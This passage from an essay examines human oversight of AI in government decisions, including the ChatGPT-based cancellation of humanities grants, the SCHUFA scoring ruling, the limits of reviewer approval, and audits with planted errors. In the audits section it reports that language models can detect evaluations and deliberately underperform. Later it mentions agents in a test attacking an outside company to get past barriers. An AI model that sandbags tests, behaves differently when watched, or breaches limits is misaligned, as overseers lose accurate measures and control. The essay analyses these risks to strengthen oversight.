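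A court can still compare the reasons given for a decision with the case file and with other decisions. If an office gives a reason in one case, a lawyer can ask why it didn't apply the same reason in a similar one. Reasons therefore still help expose bad decisions, even if writing them no longer does much to prevent those decisions.

### A ChatGPT prompt in court

American agencies have begun using language models to work on federal regulations. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using one to rescind half of them. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, describes other projects in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to use Google's Gemini to write proposed rules, and the Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to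 rescind and drafts the documents.

A federal court has examined one such project. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, museums and other recipients. McMahon's (2026) judgment in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* explains how two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to cancel. Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He didn't define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it, and neither man read the grant applications.

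ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas. Comparing the two veterans cases shows the standard it applied more clearly than the explanation for either answer does.

By law, the endowment's chair had the power to award the grants. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some of them described no connection with DEI. He asked DOGE to spare those grants, adding that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request, and Fox sent out the cancellation letters under McDonald's name. McMahon called the signature a "fig leaf". DOGE had real authority over the grants, even though McDonald had formal authority. As with Robodebt, it was people who overrode the sound objection,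 and no one required ChatGPT to justify its answers.

The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation. In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. None of these grounds depends on the use of AI, and giving the same instructions to an intern would have been just as unlawful. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) argues that the main lesson is that a language model is a tool, so an agency that adopts its output has to answer for it. The government appealed in July.

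Judicial review assumes that a court can find out how an agency decided. The use of ChatGPT made that easier here, because Fox's prompt and the answers survived in a spreadsheet. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare. But the grantees had to sue to get the evidence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government at first produced only 23 documents from the endowment, then about 3,700 after McMahon ordered a fuller search. The crude prompt also helped the grantees. If Fox had asked for a page on each grant's cost and scholarly merit, McMahon would have had to see through much more plausible reasons.

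The ruling also came 13 months after the cancellations, although a temporary order had suspended them after about four months. Scholarly associations can wait for a court more easily than a family that has lost its benefits.

### When does a score count as a decision?

A person can appeal a decision only if she knows it was made and by whom. EU data protection law gives people extra rights, including the right to ask for human review, when a decision with serious effects is "based solely on automated processing". An office might try to avoid these obligations by having a clerk approve each result.

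The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain would fall only on the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

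The same reasoning might cover a draft ruling that an official almost always signs, though courts would have to extend it from a number to a written argument. Nevada isn't subject to EU law, and its tool raises another problem because it drafts rulings on appeals. When someone appeals a mistaken decision, the next check that doesn't start with the model's draft may be a court.

### What can human approval achieve?

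*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised staff discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to recognise bad output and improve on it.

Green found that most of the research contradicted this. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-scoring tools, but typically to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. Green also argues that a nominal human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts blame for its errors onto junior staff.

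Some evidence on human review is more favourable. Green cites a study of a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff had the original reports about families as well as an algorithm's score, and overrode many of its errors. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. But the combination did improve results where the AI alone was no better than people. Human approval is therefore most likely to make decisions more accurate where the reviewer is a better judge than the model. An office may still want it elsewhere, because a person can refuse an unlawful order even if she is less accurate than the model on ordinary cases.

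These studies mostly concern scores and predictions. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that human approval makes even less sense for general-purpose models. A police officer can judge whether a narrow tool's output fits the wider situation. But when a model has done the whole analysis, she can find an error only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out herself, which takes up the time the model was supposed to save.

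Checking some answers takes much less time than producing them. In Ascher's example, a lawyer can easily check whether a proposed rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to check a model's claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant case. Ascher advises against using a model where checking its answer would take as much work as doing the task. Summarising thousands of public comments may be such a case, since finding an omission could mean reading all of them. An agency could at least try the model on an old set of comments that its staff have already analysed.

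The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used to decide on benefits or credit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do, such as watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the output. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit.

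Whenever it applies, the duty mainly concerns what overseers are able to do, so an office could comply even if its reviewers miss most errors. Training reviewers may not be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan who scored lower when GPT-4o's advice contained errors had all been trained to use AI.

### Two reviewers and one summary

Many offices require two people to approve a payment, and American missile crews need two officers to launch. These rules assume that two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same abuse. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an office acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

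A second reviewer adds much less if both reviewers rely on the same AI output. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of bad drafts. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of bad drafts get past both. Suppose instead that 20% of bad drafts leave out a fact, that nobody could detect the omission from the draft alone, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but about 21% now get past both. The second reviewer would be more useful if she worked from the original file.

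European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, and researchers have tested whether AI can identify which mammograms need the second reader. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used an AI risk score to send most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This cut readings by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. The AI recognised patterns in images and its scores came without arguments, so the result may not carry over to a model that writes rulings.

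Separating duties also protects against people who misuse AI. Fox wrote the ChatGPT prompt, prepared the list of grants to cancel and sent the letters. If a different official had controlled the letters, McDonald's objection might have stopped some of them.

### Audits and planted mistakes

An audit can mislead if the delegate behaves differently when someone is checking. Officials sometimes do, and so can software. Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and polluted less during them. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that language models can also detect evaluations and can deliberately do worse on a test. An auditor can get round this by sampling real cases after the model has finished them and checking each against a source the model didn't supply.

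Offices also need to audit the reviewers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight" when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to change anything. It recommends testing whether reviewers have real power and recording how often their overrides are correct. Nevada's contract requires nine out of ten of the tool's rulings to be right, but that standard doesn't measure whether the referees catch the tool's errors.

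One way to measure how often reviewers catch a model's errors is to plant mistakes. Airport security systems project images of weapons onto X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A benefits office could add 100 drafts with known errors to its reviewers' work over a few months, and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The test would clearly show a fall to 30% after the office introduced a more persuasive model. The ordinary record of overrides would make that model look more accurate, because reviewers would be correcting it less often. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones, including omissions, or the test would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

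Green wants evidence of this sort before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show that any human oversight works, and then get public approval. This would have exposed Robodebt's averaging early, if officials had described it honestly. With language models, an office would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model. Reviewers' behaviour can change too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

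### Limits on scope and time

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that audits and approvals often come too late, because the designers have already set the system's goals. Santoro would have officials decide before the system starts what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it must hand over to a person. The system would also pause automatically if its results moved outside an expected range. Santoro supports this proposal with an imaginary city rather than a trial. An automatic pause depends on someone choosing the right thing to measure. Averaging debts, for example, would have passed any test that counted only the money raised.

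Organisations already keep many AI agents under tight limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of 86 systems in use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In an office with 1,000 cases and half-hour reviews, the first system would need 48 more hours of staff time. An office that compares only accuracy could therefore choose a system it doesn't have enough staff to supervise.

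Ascher proposes limiting a model's output to what people can properly review. If an agency's reviewers can check 200 drafts a week, the model should produce no more than 200. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a manager's "span of control" to ask how many agents one person can oversee before errors become too common. They also want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous. Tomašev and colleagues don't test these proposals.

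A limit is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the model following it. For example, payment software can reject the fifty-first suspension in a day even if the model ignores an instruction to stop at 50 or gives reasons for an exception. The attack by OpenAI agents on an outside company during a test suggests that capable agents may still find a way past such barriers. An office can also make the model's permission to suspend payments expire after a year, or whenever the supplier updates the model, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it.

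### Remedies aimed at persuasion

Researchers have tested several ways to stop a model from talking people round, but not on officials deciding real cases.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence outside the chat | Members of the public solving mazes or answering questions | They followed wrong advice less often if it was easy to check or came with sources |
| Have a second model criticise the first | Members of the public, and weaker models acting as judges | People's accuracy rose after a debate; the models benefited only in some pairings |
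| Make the output shorter and slower | Members of the public discussing politics | The AI lost its lead over coached debaters but was still about as persuasive as they were |
| Record a human judgement before showing the AI's | Members of the public choosing healthier ingredients | They relied less on wrong advice, but disliked the extra effort |

The last result comes from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. It combined three designs that made people think before accepting advice. Only one of them had people decide first, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. The pathology experts who later gave up 7% of their correct estimates had also decided first, but so had everyone else in that trial, so it can't be used to measure how much deciding first helped.

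Recording a judgement first also lets an office measure the model's influence. If a referee writes down her view, consults the model and then rules, the office can count how often she changed her mind and have someone else check whether she was right to. But she has to study the case before reading the draft, which removes much of the time saved. An office could limit the extra work by doing this for a random tenth of its cases.

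Checking outside the chat is probably the best way to deal with factual claims, but it can't settle whether a delay was "unreasonable". For such disputes, an office could let a referee who still has doubts pass the file to a colleague without the chat. The colleague might also get the case wrong, but she wouldn't have spent half an hour listening to one side. This appears to be untested, but an office could test it fairly easily by giving colleagues some disputed files with the chat and others without it.

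### The case for nuclear fail-safe reviews

Nuclear forces depend almost entirely on checks made before a launch, because no office can appeal against a launch or audit a sample of launches afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are regular, independent examinations of how a country could use its nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority. Congress ordered such a review for American forces in a 2021 law.

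The main argument for broader reviews is that a promise to keep a human in the loop covers only the end of the process. AI is starting to be used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, which can all affect what leaders believe about an attack. The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from a test simulation and a faulty chip in a message link, and a review of only the president's decision would have missed both. In a broader review, reviewers could trace every point where AI output enters a warning or a briefing, then feed in false data to see whether the officers notice.

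The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier reviews assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a language model. Reviewers would therefore have to test people and machines together, because testing the model alone would reveal little about how an officer on duty would respond to it. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever a new model came into use, which could happen several times between scheduled reviews.
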